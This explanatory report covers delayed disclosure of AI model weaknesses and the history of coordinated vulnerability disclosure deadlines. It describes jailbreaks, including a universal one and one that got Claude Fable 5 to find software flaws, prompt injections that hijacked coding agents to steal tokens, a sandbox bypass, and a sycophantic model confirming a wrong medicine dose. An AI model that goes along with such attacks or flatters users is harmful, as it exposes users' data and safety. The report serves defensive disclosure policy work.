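# Delayed disclosure of weaknesses in AI models

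## What is a weakness in an AI model, and how does it come to be kept secret?

A weakness in an AI model is a reproducible way in which the model or its safeguards fail in security, safety or reliability. Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, and using classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block harmful requests or answers. Whoever finds a weakness has to decide whom to tell and when. Delayed disclosure means that only a few people know about it for some weeks or months, often so that the developer (the company or group that trains and supplies the model) can fix it first. Computer security has a customary procedure for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which those who can fix a flaw are told first and the public is told later, on an agreed or announced date.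 AI companies have adopted parts of that procedure, but unevenly.

### Kinds of weakness

The best-known kind of weakness is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. A chatbot that should refuse to explain how to make a bomb may answer if the right text is added around the question. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank briefing, describes an early example called "Do Anything Now", a passage that people could attach to almost any forbidden question when ChatGPT was new. That made it a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one particular behavior and little else.

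People can disagree sharply about how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, and had it identify several software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that let someone break a system's security. The US government restricted foreign access to the model three days after its launch. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) because weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so more such cases are likely.

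In a prompt injection, the model follows hostile instructions that someone other than the user has placed in something it reads, such as a web page or an email. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the security researcher Aonan Guan used this method to hijack AI agents from all three companies through their connections to the code-hosting service GitHub, and obtained secret keys and access tokens.

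Models can also leak their training data. Someone's home address, copied from an obscure web page during training, might turn up in an answer to a stranger. The person harmed need not be a user. Vendors mostly accept reports of related problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined vendors' policies for receiving reports and paying bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and sorted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities by whether vendors wanted reports of them. Attacks that infer private facts about training data belonged to a group with eligibility rates above 80%. However, seven vendors ruled out some reports on the ground that the supposed attack was just the model behaving as expected.

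Some weaknesses can cause harm without an attacker. For example, a model that tends to agree with users may confirm a wrong dose of medicine. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls these behavioral flaws and handles them separately from security vulnerabilities. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines a security vulnerability as a problem that is clearly undesirable, gives malicious actors real help in causing near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible technical fix. A tendency to agree with users usually does not meet the last two criteria. The usual reasons for delaying disclosure are therefore weaker, and Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing.

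Finally, the software around a model has vulnerabilities like any other software. The security company Wiz found a vulnerability in six AI coding assistants, from Amazon, Anthropic, Augment, Cursor, Google and Windsurf. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes it as a blind spot of the whole product category. In several of the tools, a programmer would approve a change to a harmless-looking file when the assistant was about to write somewhere sensitive. Ordinary code changes can fix this kind of flaw, while jailbreaks seldom have such a definite fix.

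None of these is yet an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. Keeping a weakness secret therefore mostly conceals what could happen. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a flaw, which may never have hurt anyone, from an incident, which is a matter of record.

### Who could act on the news

The person who finds a weakness may work for the developer, another company or a government. The finder may also be a criminal or an independent researcher, meaning someone who tests a model without being the developer's employee or contractor. At first, the finder alone decides whether to report the weakness, publish it, sell it or do nothing.

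The developer can usually do the most about a weakness, because it can retrain the model, change a classifier, ban accounts or withdraw the product. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding.

Rival developers could check their own models, and they'd often have reason to, because an attack that works on one model tends to work on others. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that one of the two jailbreaks worked with almost identical wording on the products of eight companies. The center is a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports to everyone affected and arranges the date of publication.

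One company may not learn of a weakness reported to another, even if nobody decided to keep it secret. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

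Deployers, the businesses that build a product or service on someone else's model, can switch off a feature, cut the model's access to customer records or move to a different supplier. Users have fewer options, but they can install an update, double-check certain kinds of answers or choose another product. These small precautions can help a lot with prompt injection and unreliable answers, but they do almost nothing to prevent a stranger from using a jailbreak to get help building a weapon.

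Governments can test a weakness, warn likely targets and, in extreme cases, restrict the model. CNAS proposes that US agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the danger, which might mean helping to secure the systems attackers would target. In June 2026 the government took a much blunter approach and barred foreign nationals from Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

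### Existence, protection and technique

Disclosing a weakness can mean telling people that it exists, telling them how to protect themselves, or giving them the technique, including the prompts or steps that make it work. These can be decided separately, although arguments about secrecy often treat them as one decision. Different people need different information. A developer generally needs the technique, because a weakness is hard to fix without reproducing it, but a deployer can decide whether to disconnect a tool without knowing the technique.

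In its account of the Fable 5 episode, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a jailbreak existed, roughly what it had allowed and what the company had done about it, but did not publish the prompts. Protective advice can also leave out such details, because users can follow it without learning how an attack works. After a flaw became known in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* advised users to update at once and to limit what AI agents can reach.

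Some people want to make this separation standard practice. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose that researchers could describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or a reasonable period has passed, while the developer could keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Transluce also reserves the option to give developers more detail than the public.

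A warning that leaves out the technique still reveals a little about it. Announcing that a model fails on a certain subject shows attackers where to look, and advice to disconnect the mailbox suggests that the attack comes through the mailbox. How much a hint helps them depends on how hard the rest is to work out. The need to keep the technique secret is a reason to word a warning carefully, but it is seldom a sufficient reason to give no warning.

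### Six routes to secrecy

Secrecy is hardest to see when it begins inside the developer. Its staff attack their own models, fix what they can and keep the findings internal, so nobody outside can say how many weaknesses stay undisclosed. Plausible motives include embarrassment and legal caution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a record of a model's risks could later help someone suing for negligence, which is a reason not to write the finding down at all.

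An embargo is a more open arrangement in which people told of a flaw agree not to make it public, normally for a limited time. Transluce generally won't delay publishing a security vulnerability in a public system for more than 60 days after telling the developer, unless the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix it and both sides agree to wait. Even when a coordinator is in charge, the waiting time can differ a lot between companies. For the two jailbreaks of 2025, the CERT Coordination Center notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published on April 25. The first group had 50 days and X had 17. According to the published summary, "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services, but the company-by-company entries contain only one statement, from DeepSeek. Users of the other products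 could not have told from those entries whether they had received a fix.

A non-disclosure agreement replaces the informal understanding with a contract, which may have no end date. For instance, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's bounty program for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent.

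People who find a weakness sometimes tell nobody, or disclose only part of it. They can have a good reason. Transluce, for example, may withhold some of the exact attack texts so that it can check later whether a developer has fixed the underlying problem. Others may keep quiet to make money. In July 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) described a Russian-speaking actor called Trim who had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. A seller like that would put the product at risk by reporting the weakness to the developer.

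A finder may also report a weakness and get no answer. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. By Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, the only response was automated. This is perhaps the worst route to secrecy, because the finder can't safely publish and doesn't know whether anyone is working on a fix. Vendors may also stop responding after a first reply. Wiz told six vendors about a flaw in their coding assistants. Three shipped fixes, Anthropic disputed the finding, and Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but then stopped responding without shipping a fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*.

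The last route is the silent fix, a repair made without telling users that the flaw existed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Guan accused Anthropic of one in 2026, over a way past the barrier that keeps Claude Code from sending data to unapproved addresses. ThaiCERT dates the repair to March 27 and its release to March 31. Anthropic did not mention it in the release notes or request a CVE number, the identifier under which a public catalog lists software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report arrived, and that the change was in a public code repository. Both accounts can be true, because people who read the repository, including some attackers, can learn of a fix there while nearly everyone who runs the tool does not.

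Companies that pay for a report of a weakness don't always disclose it either. Anthropic paid $100 for Guan's prompt injections, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. The Next Web reported that none of them published an advisory, which left users of older versions unaware of the risk.

### One weakness from discovery to publication

The following case is invented, but every step resembles something that happens. Developers A and B each sell an assistant that reads and answers email. A travel agency has built its booking service on an older version of A's assistant. For each date, the table lists only the people who learn something new.

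| Date | What happens | Learn that it exists | Learn how to protect themselves | Learn the technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | An independent researcher finds that hidden text in an attachment makes A's assistant forward private mail | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher |
| March 5 | The researcher reports it to A and announces a 60-day embargo, ending May 4 | Nobody yet; the report sits in an inbox | Nobody | Nobody |
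| March 19 | A's security team reads the report and reproduces the attack | A's security team | A's security team | A's security team |
| April 2 | The same text works on B's assistant; the researcher tells a coordinator, which alerts B | Coordinator, B | Coordinator, B | Coordinator, B |
| April 10 | A fraud gang discovers the attack on its own | Gang | Gang | Gang |
| April 20 | A repairs its newest version and leaves the repair out of the release notes | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
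| April 27 | A news site reports a rumor of an unspecified flaw in A's assistant | Readers, including the travel agency | Nobody | Nobody |
| May 4 | The researcher and the coordinator publish an advisory: affected products, safe versions, advice to disconnect mailboxes until repaired | General public | General public, including the travel agency | Nobody |
| June 15 | B finishes its repair and the researcher publishes the full method | Nobody new | Nobody new | General public |

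If the researcher had published everything on March 2, any fraudster could have used the method for seven weeks before A had a repair. The embargo prevented that, but it did not protect against the gang, which had the technique from April 10, while the agency's mailboxes were still connected. The gang's finding is an example of rediscovery, in which someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already knows and keeps secret. Nobody inside the embargo could see it happen.

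The travel agency fares badly because A's silent fix doesn't reach the older version the agency runs, and the rumor gives it reason to worry but no guidance on what to do. From March 19, A's security team knew enough to advise its business customers to disconnect their mailboxes, and could have done so without revealing the hidden text. B's customers get something closer to such a warning. From May 4 they know what to switch off, and the researcher withholds the method for six more weeks while B finishes its repair.

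## How does computer security decide when to publish a vulnerability?

The researcher in the invented case set a publication date and brought in a coordinator. Both practices come from computer security, where researchers and vendors (the companies that make the affected products) argued over them for more than two decades. They disagreed mostly about who should decide how long everyone else waits to learn about a vulnerability.

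### From private reports to full disclosure

On November 2, 1988, a self-copying program now known as the Morris worm began spreading from a computer at MIT. Within hours it hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris Worm*. Communications of the ACM recounts that two people who had helped with the response proposed a standing team in a memo to the head of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and that the Computer Emergency Response Team was founded at Carnegie Mellon University on November 14. DARPA (1988) wanted the team to be a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities, because no single organization could keep experts on every kind of computer and network in use. The team's coordination center, CERT/CC, later handled the two jailbreaks of 2025.

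Vixie (1994), defending CERT's cautious early routine, described how CERT passed a report to the vendors, some of which made a patch while others ignored it. CERT then told the public that the hole existed and where to find patches and workarounds, but left out the details. On the same day, Corey (1994) complained that these advisories often left readers wondering what the bug was. Someone who runs a different version of the same code can't tell from a list of patched products whether their version is vulnerable too. So withholding the technique can also reduce protection, at least for people whose software isn't on the list.

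Both messages appeared on Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in November 1993. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes it as a hub of the full-disclosure movement, whose members published the details of a vulnerability to everyone at once. For the list's first year and a half, no moderator could remove posts. Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers already knew many of the published methods, so publication mainly helped administrators check their own machines. Opponents thought it armed attackers, and some called the pressure it put on vendors extortion.

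Microsoft faced more of this pressure than anyone. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exploited weak password protection in Windows NT. Most of the security community considered this a flaw, but Microsoft denied it was one. Several years of public embarrassment followed, and by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority. Microsoft then began hiring some of its critics.

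Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"*, explains in economic terms why private reports had failed. A vulnerability mostly harms users, so the vendor has little reason to spend money fixing it until it brings bad publicity. Schneier says vendors ignored private reports and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced a vulnerability without the details, vendors called it theoretical. They began to issue patches only when researchers published everything. Schneier was advocating full disclosure, and even in Vixie's description some vendors responded to a quiet report. But the economic explanation also accounts for the later compromise, in which researchers tell the vendor privately and publish later. Schneier argues that this works only as long as the vendor believes publication will follow.

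Vendors and some researchers called the compromise "responsible disclosure". In July 2010, Google's security staff complained in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) that vendors were using the term to justify delaying repairs, sometimes for years, while attackers often found the same flaws. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. In the same month, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) introduced the name now in general use. Under Microsoft's definition, which set no time limit, the finder withholds the details until the vendor has had a chance to offer a fully tested fix, and goes public sooner only if attacks are already under way.

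As a result, "coordinated disclosure" still has two senses. Google Project Zero (2019), which looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other firms' products, uses it to mean letting the vendor choose the publication date. Its researchers worked that way for over a decade and found that many vulnerabilities took more than six months to fix and some were never fixed. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) uses it more broadly, for any process that reduces attackers' advantage while someone deals with the vulnerability. In that sense coordinated disclosure can include a firm deadline, and CERT/CC itself sets one.

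### From report to publication

Disclosure is simplest when it involves one researcher and one vendor. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of CERT/CC that this kind of disclosure was largely a solved problem.

Disclosure begins with a private report to the vendor, usually through an email address or form that the vendor provides. The vendor should acknowledge the report, and experienced researchers plan for when it doesn't. The Zero Day Initiative is a program that pays researchers for vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, staff try again after five business days and may turn to an intermediary after five more. If they still can't reach the vendor, they may publish fifteen business days after the first attempt.

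Once somebody has read the report, the vendor's engineers try to reproduce the flaw. They estimate what an attacker could do with it and decide how urgent it is. Then they write a fix and test it. Testing can take much longer than writing the fix if the program runs on many kinds of machine. The time needed also depends on the type of product. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the updated web edition, contrasts online services, whose providers can often update most customers quickly, with devices that need new firmware or even physical replacement.

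A vulnerability gets a number in the CVE catalogue before publication, so that deployers, journalists and makers of scanning tools can be sure they mean the same flaw. Many vendors can assign numbers for their own products. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC offers the vendor the chance to assign the number and does so itself if the vendor declines or can't. The number should be ready by the first public mention to avoid confusion, so Google (2015) promised to obtain one in advance even when a vendor had missed its deadline. Anthropic skipped this step when it quietly repaired Claude Code, so a company searching the catalogue would not have found the flaw.

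Someone then drafts an advisory, a notice of what the flaw affects and how to get the patch or limit the damage. If CERT/CC is coordinating, it sends the draft and the CVE number to the vendor and the researcher for comment, typically one or two weeks before publication, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. A vendor that disagrees can have its own statement published with the advisory. On the agreed date, the vendor, the researcher and often CERT/CC publish their advisories. The CVE record goes public, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database adds an entry based on it. Most users are still unprotected then because they haven't installed the patch. Householder and colleagues consider the process finished only when nobody involved has more to do and nobody else needs to be told.

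### Three deadlines

In October 2000, CERT/CC announced on the Bugtraq mailing list that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It still aims for 45 days, reasoning that large organizations already find this deadline hard to meet and that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help.

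Until 2010, the Zero Day Initiative set no deadline and waited for a patch however long it took. When it introduced a six-month limit, about 120 reported vulnerabilities were still unfixed, some of them three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. It has since cut the limit to 120 days.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability, then users 30 days to install the patch. If a vendor ships a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the technical details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, it publishes them that day.

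| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Zero Day Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days from the first report | 90 days from the report | 120 days for a vendor that responds |
| No fix by then | Publishes an advisory | Publishes the technical details | Publishes a limited advisory with protective advice |
| Reasons to shorten | Active attacks or an especially serious threat | Active attacks, which cut the deadline to 7 days | A faulty earlier patch, which cuts it to 30, 60 or 90 days depending on the danger |
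| Reasons to extend | Repairs that require changing a standard or the core of an operating system | A fix due within 14 days after the deadline | Rare circumstances, at its own discretion |

Project Zero's 14-day grace period resulted from a dispute with Microsoft. On January 11, 2015, Google published flaws in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft was due to patch them, and a senior Microsoft security manager publicly criticized the decision, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. A month later, Google agreed to wait up to two weeks past the deadline for any vendor that names a patch release date before the deadline passes. It also stopped letting deadlines expire on weekends and US public holidays.

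Active attacks shorten the wait under both the CERT/CC and the Project Zero rules, because attackers already know about the flaw and secrecy mostly keeps it from their targets. Project Zero limits the wait after a patch to 30 days for a similar reason. Attackers study each patch to learn what it fixed, and Project Zero has seen them work out the full details quickly even when the vendor and the researcher tried to withhold them. Defenders seldom have the resources for that work, so a long silence after the patch would mostly disadvantage them.

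### What a known date does to a vendor

If a researcher sets no publication date, the vendor saves some engineering time with every week it delays a fix, while users bear the risk. If the researcher's first email says the vulnerability will be published on day 90, the vendor knows that further delay will bring bad publicity, which it can avoid by shipping a fix in time. Under full disclosure, the vendor can't avoid bad publicity by working quickly, because the publicity comes before it has started on a fix.

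The vendor also has to believe that the deadline will be enforced. If a researcher negotiates each case, every vendor has a reason to argue that its own deserves an exception. Google promises to treat all vendors alike, including its own product teams, and by July 2025 Project Zero had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines. A vendor might still try to avoid the deadline by claiming that the report describes no real vulnerability. If a vendor declines to fix a reported issue, Project Zero publishes the report with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It believes this has made vendors judge reports much more carefully.

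By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities that counted toward its record, and it had to publish 95 of them without a patch. Vendors met the deadline 95.5% of the time, counting fixes that arrived during the grace period. Since the two-week grace period was introduced, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 vulnerabilities within 90 days, or about 85%. They fixed another 238 during the grace period and missed the deadline on the remaining 60.

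Google's early figures looked even better. In February 2015 it said that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 bugs within 90 days. The share was 95% for the 73 bugs that Google had reported and vendors had fixed since the previous October, but that group could include only fairly quick fixes, because just four and a half months had passed.

As of November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's public table, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 closed reports from that year, 54 of them closed within 90 days. Six others had passed their deadlines with no fix, and five of those concerned Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products.

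This evidence doesn't show what the same vendors would have done without a deadline. The best comparison is with earlier practice, and it favors deadlines. Project Zero saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years and another double the frequency of its security updates. The Zero Day Initiative says in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches* that its move from 180 to 120 days helped reduce the time vendors took. However, both organizations are assessing their own deadlines, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors now prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore come from vendors taking longer to fix bugs reported by other researchers. Even so, the Zero Day Initiative's three-year-old backlog suggests that waiting without a deadline didn't work better.

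The main objection to publishing a vulnerability before it is fixed is that attackers can use the details. Microsoft said in 2010 that, over the previous ten years, it had seen exploitation become significantly more likely once details were public. Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could generally have managed without the report. This seems a fair answer for the complicated flaws that Project Zero mostly studies. It is weaker for flaws that take little work to use, which Project Zero itself says opportunistic attackers prefer to wait for. Jailbreaks that anyone can paste into a chat window are among the easiest flaws to use.

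### When many companies share the flaw

A flaw in a shared component or a common design may affect dozens of companies, and Manion told the Senate that coordinating so many companies remained an unsolved problem. CERT/CC prefers to tell the original makers of the faulty part first, since they can do the most to repair it, and then the companies that build the part into their own products. In rare cases it also tells large service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and national response teams shortly before publication, so that they can keep essential systems running and give the public accurate advice.

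Some vulnerabilities require every affected company to write its own fix. For others, one company writes the fix and the rest have to wait for it before updating their products. Either way, the company that finishes first will usually want to protect its customers at once, but its update can show attackers where to look in products that are still unrepaired. Coordinators therefore sometimes delay telling a company about a vulnerability if its policy doesn't permit a long embargo, or if they don't trust it to keep one. That company's customers then get a hurried patch, or have no patch on the day the vulnerability is published.

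Every added party also raises the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each company had an independent 2% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five companies and about 64% with fifty. A longer embargo gives each company more time to leak the secret, so Manion recommends shorter embargoes for wider groups. Even if nobody talks, outsiders can sometimes guess the flaw from the repairs that programmers are making in public code.

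CERT/CC and Project Zero respond to this risk in opposite ways. CERT/CC tells a fairly wide group, often including vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organizations CERT/CC had told, across 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, so the real leak rate must be far below the one in the illustration. Project Zero tells only whoever is responsible for the fix and generally asks vendors not to pass the report on. It has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

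Since July 2025, Project Zero has been trying a way to help companies that build on a vendor's product without giving them the details of a vulnerability. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it announces which vendor received the report, which product it concerns and when the 90 days run out (Willis, 2025). The companies then know that a repair is coming and can ask about it. Project Zero thinks attackers learn very little from the announcement, because any complex software contains vulnerabilities anyway.

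### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known test of a large embargo involved Meltdown and Spectre, vulnerabilities in modern processors. To save time, these processors guess what a program will do next and do the work early. The vulnerabilities let an attacker use traces of this guesswork to infer the contents of off-limits memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Cloud computing was particularly exposed because unrelated customers share machines. Software updates could block some of the attacks, but fully fixing most of them required new chips.

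Several research teams found the flaws independently. Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. It lists the embargo as 216 days long, which puts the start at June 1 and the normal 90-day deadline at August 30. After consulting the affected companies, it extended the deadline to January 9, 2018, because the flaws and their fixes were complex. This is the longest extension Project Zero has listed.

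Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and other parts of Google also learned of the flaws before the public did. Some of Intel's customers, reportedly including Chinese companies, learned of them before Intel told the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of the seven companies Congress first questioned had told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's own warning center. Senators later questioned twelve companies, and only IBM reported contacting the US government before publication, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. Intel said it saw no need to tell the authorities about the flaws because hackers had not exploited them.

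The first public information about the flaws appeared in November 2017. Around the new year, outside experts noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw. A tweet drew wider attention, according to CyberScoop, and the technology site The Register published a report. The companies went public on January 3, six days before the planned date, and Intel contacted US-CERT the same day.

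Security teams around the world that had not been told in advance had to work out what the flaws were, whether their own systems were vulnerable and which updates to trust, while the story was in the headlines. Manion thinks this drew attention away from problems that may have been more pressing, and that the publicity exceeded the actual danger. The people who defend power grids, hospitals and similar systems were in a particularly bad position, because they have to test an update thoroughly before installing it and had no time to do so. The committee chairmen John Thune and Greg Walden wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) that late notice to companies in this position can significantly increase the risks.

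Testing would have been worthwhile, because many of the updates were faulty. Intel's made some computers unstable. One Microsoft update stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting, and another, for Windows 7 and Server 2008, let any user take complete control of the computer. The secrecy was only partly to blame, since Intel and Microsoft had both been inside the embargo and the repairs were very difficult. The sudden change of date probably contributed, but the embargo mainly denied everyone else the chance to catch such mistakes before the updates reached them.

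Manion nonetheless judged the process reasonably successful. Competitors cooperated, and the big service providers protected many users at once. But Manion thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak, since a secret of this size was unlikely to last so long anyway. Manion spoke for one of the organizations that the companies had left out, and so had a stake in the answer. Still, neither CERT/CC nor US-CERT caused the leak that did occur, and Manion knew of no leak that US-CERT had ever caused.

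Telling governments sooner is difficult because a vendor with customers worldwide has to decide which governments to tell. Governments are also regulators and large customers, and a vendor may doubt that all of them would use the information only for defense. Microsoft already gave advance notice to governments that qualified for its security program, but only five days before planned publication. Meltdown and Spectre became public six days early, so that notice would have arrived a day after the disclosure.

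## When does secrecy reduce harm, and when does it add to it?

Every embargo rests on a guess that no attacker will find the flaw before users are safe. The companies that kept Meltdown and Spectre secret for seven months had little data to support that guess, and a researcher who gives an AI developer 60 days before publishing has little as well. If an attacker finds the flaw during the embargo, waiting adds whatever damage the attacker does before there is a fix. Publishing does harm when people who read about the flaw use it before users have protected themselves.

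### The cost of waiting

Let p be the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within a year, and assume the risk is the same every day. The chance that somebody finds it within t days is then 1 − (1 − p)^(t/365). If p is 5.7%, a figure from a RAND study described below, the chance over a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. If p is 20%, it is about 5.4%. If p is 90%, a hypothetical figure that might apply if many people searched the same code with the same powerful tools, it is about 43%.

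The damage also depends on when the attacker finds the flaw. Someone who finds it on day 2 has almost three months to use it before the fix arrives, while someone who finds it on day 89 has one day. When the rate of discovery is low, an attacker who finds the flaw does so, on average, about halfway through the secrecy period. Multiplying the chance of discovery by the average time left before the fix gives the expected number of attack-days, where one attack-day is a day on which one attacker can use the secret flaw.

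| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance within 30 days | Chance within 90 days | Expected attack-days, 30-day embargo | Expected attack-days, 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| 90% (invented) | 17% | 43% | 2.7 | 21 |

Tripling the embargo's length multiplies expected attack-days by eight or nine, because it increases both the chance of discovery and the head start. At the lower rates, the third month of an embargo adds about five times as much risk as the first.

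The table counts every rediscovery as an attack, which overstates the danger because many of the people who find flaws are honest. But it leaves out any attacker who already knew of the flaw on the first day. If an attacker was already using the flaw when the researcher found it, a 90-day embargo allows 90 attack-days, whatever the value of p.

### The cost of publishing

Suppose the researcher publishes the full technique on the first day and the fix still takes 90 days. Even if all the readers together do no more damage per day than one secret attacker would, the result is 90 attack-days of damage, minus whatever users prevent by acting on the news. Waiting would have led to 0.65 attack-days at the 5.7% rate, so users would have to prevent more than 99% of the damage for immediate publication to be better. At the invented 90% rate, they would still have to prevent about 76%.

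If an attacker already knows about the flaw, publishing it reduces harm if users can then prevent more damage than new attackers add. For example, if new attackers double the daily damage, users have to prevent half of the new total to keep damage at its previous level.

The comparison also changes if the vendor would otherwise do nothing. Some flaws in the Zero Day Initiative's old backlog had gone unfixed for three years. In that time, even a 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate produces about 91 expected attack-days, roughly the same as publishing at once and getting a fix 90 days later. The strongest argument for a deadline is that it prevents these very long waits, which account for most of the danger from a rarely rediscovered flaw. If the vendor believes the deadline will be enforced, usually nobody has to publish an unfixed flaw.

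It is less clear whether publicity improves vendors' behavior in other ways. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, saw no good data showing that embarrassment pushes vendors to produce more secure software, and some anecdotes suggesting that it doesn't. The later figures from Google Project Zero don't settle this because they measure how quickly vendors repair reported flaws, and a vendor could repair flaws much faster while still shipping just as many.

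A researcher can also publish a warning and keep the technique secret. Suppose the warning doubles the rate at which attackers find the flaw but lets half of the users protect themselves. The expected damage stays about the same. If two-thirds of users protect themselves, the expected damage falls by a third. A warning adds less risk when the flaw is easy to find, because attackers would probably have found it anyway.

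### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The 5.7% figure comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Ablon and Bogart (2017). They studied 207 exploits (programs that use a vulnerability to attack a system) from a private group that the report calls BUSBY, spanning 2002 to 2016. Over the whole period, about 40% of the underlying vulnerabilities became public through somebody else's work.

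To get a yearly rate, they supposed that the group removed its dead exploits every 365 days, and calculated the share that would have died in each interval. The median was 5.76%. With removal every 90 days, it was 0.87%, somewhat below the 1.4% in the table. The rate in bad years could be well above the median, because the standard deviation of the yearly rate was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median.

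In the same report, Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long an exploit survives, using 127 exploits that were clearly either alive or dead and had a known discovery date. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years, but a quarter of the exploits were dead within 1.51 years, or about 17% a year in that early period. This estimate uses a different set of exploits from the 5.7% figure, since it leaves out those with an uncertain status and those that worked only on abandoned or rewritten software. Even so, 5.7% is at the low end of what RAND's data support.

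Another problem with using the figure to judge embargoes is that it measures how often the public learned of a flaw that a private group was holding. It doesn't measure how often a second group was secretly holding the same flaw, which is what a potential victim would want to know. Ablon and Bogart think this overlap could be higher than the figure, because such groups may use similar methods, or lower, because none of them needs many exploits for the same target. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made a similar criticism and called the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic.

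Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied a situation closer to an embargo, in which somebody has reported a flaw and the developer has not yet made it public. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of these flaws. The share was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

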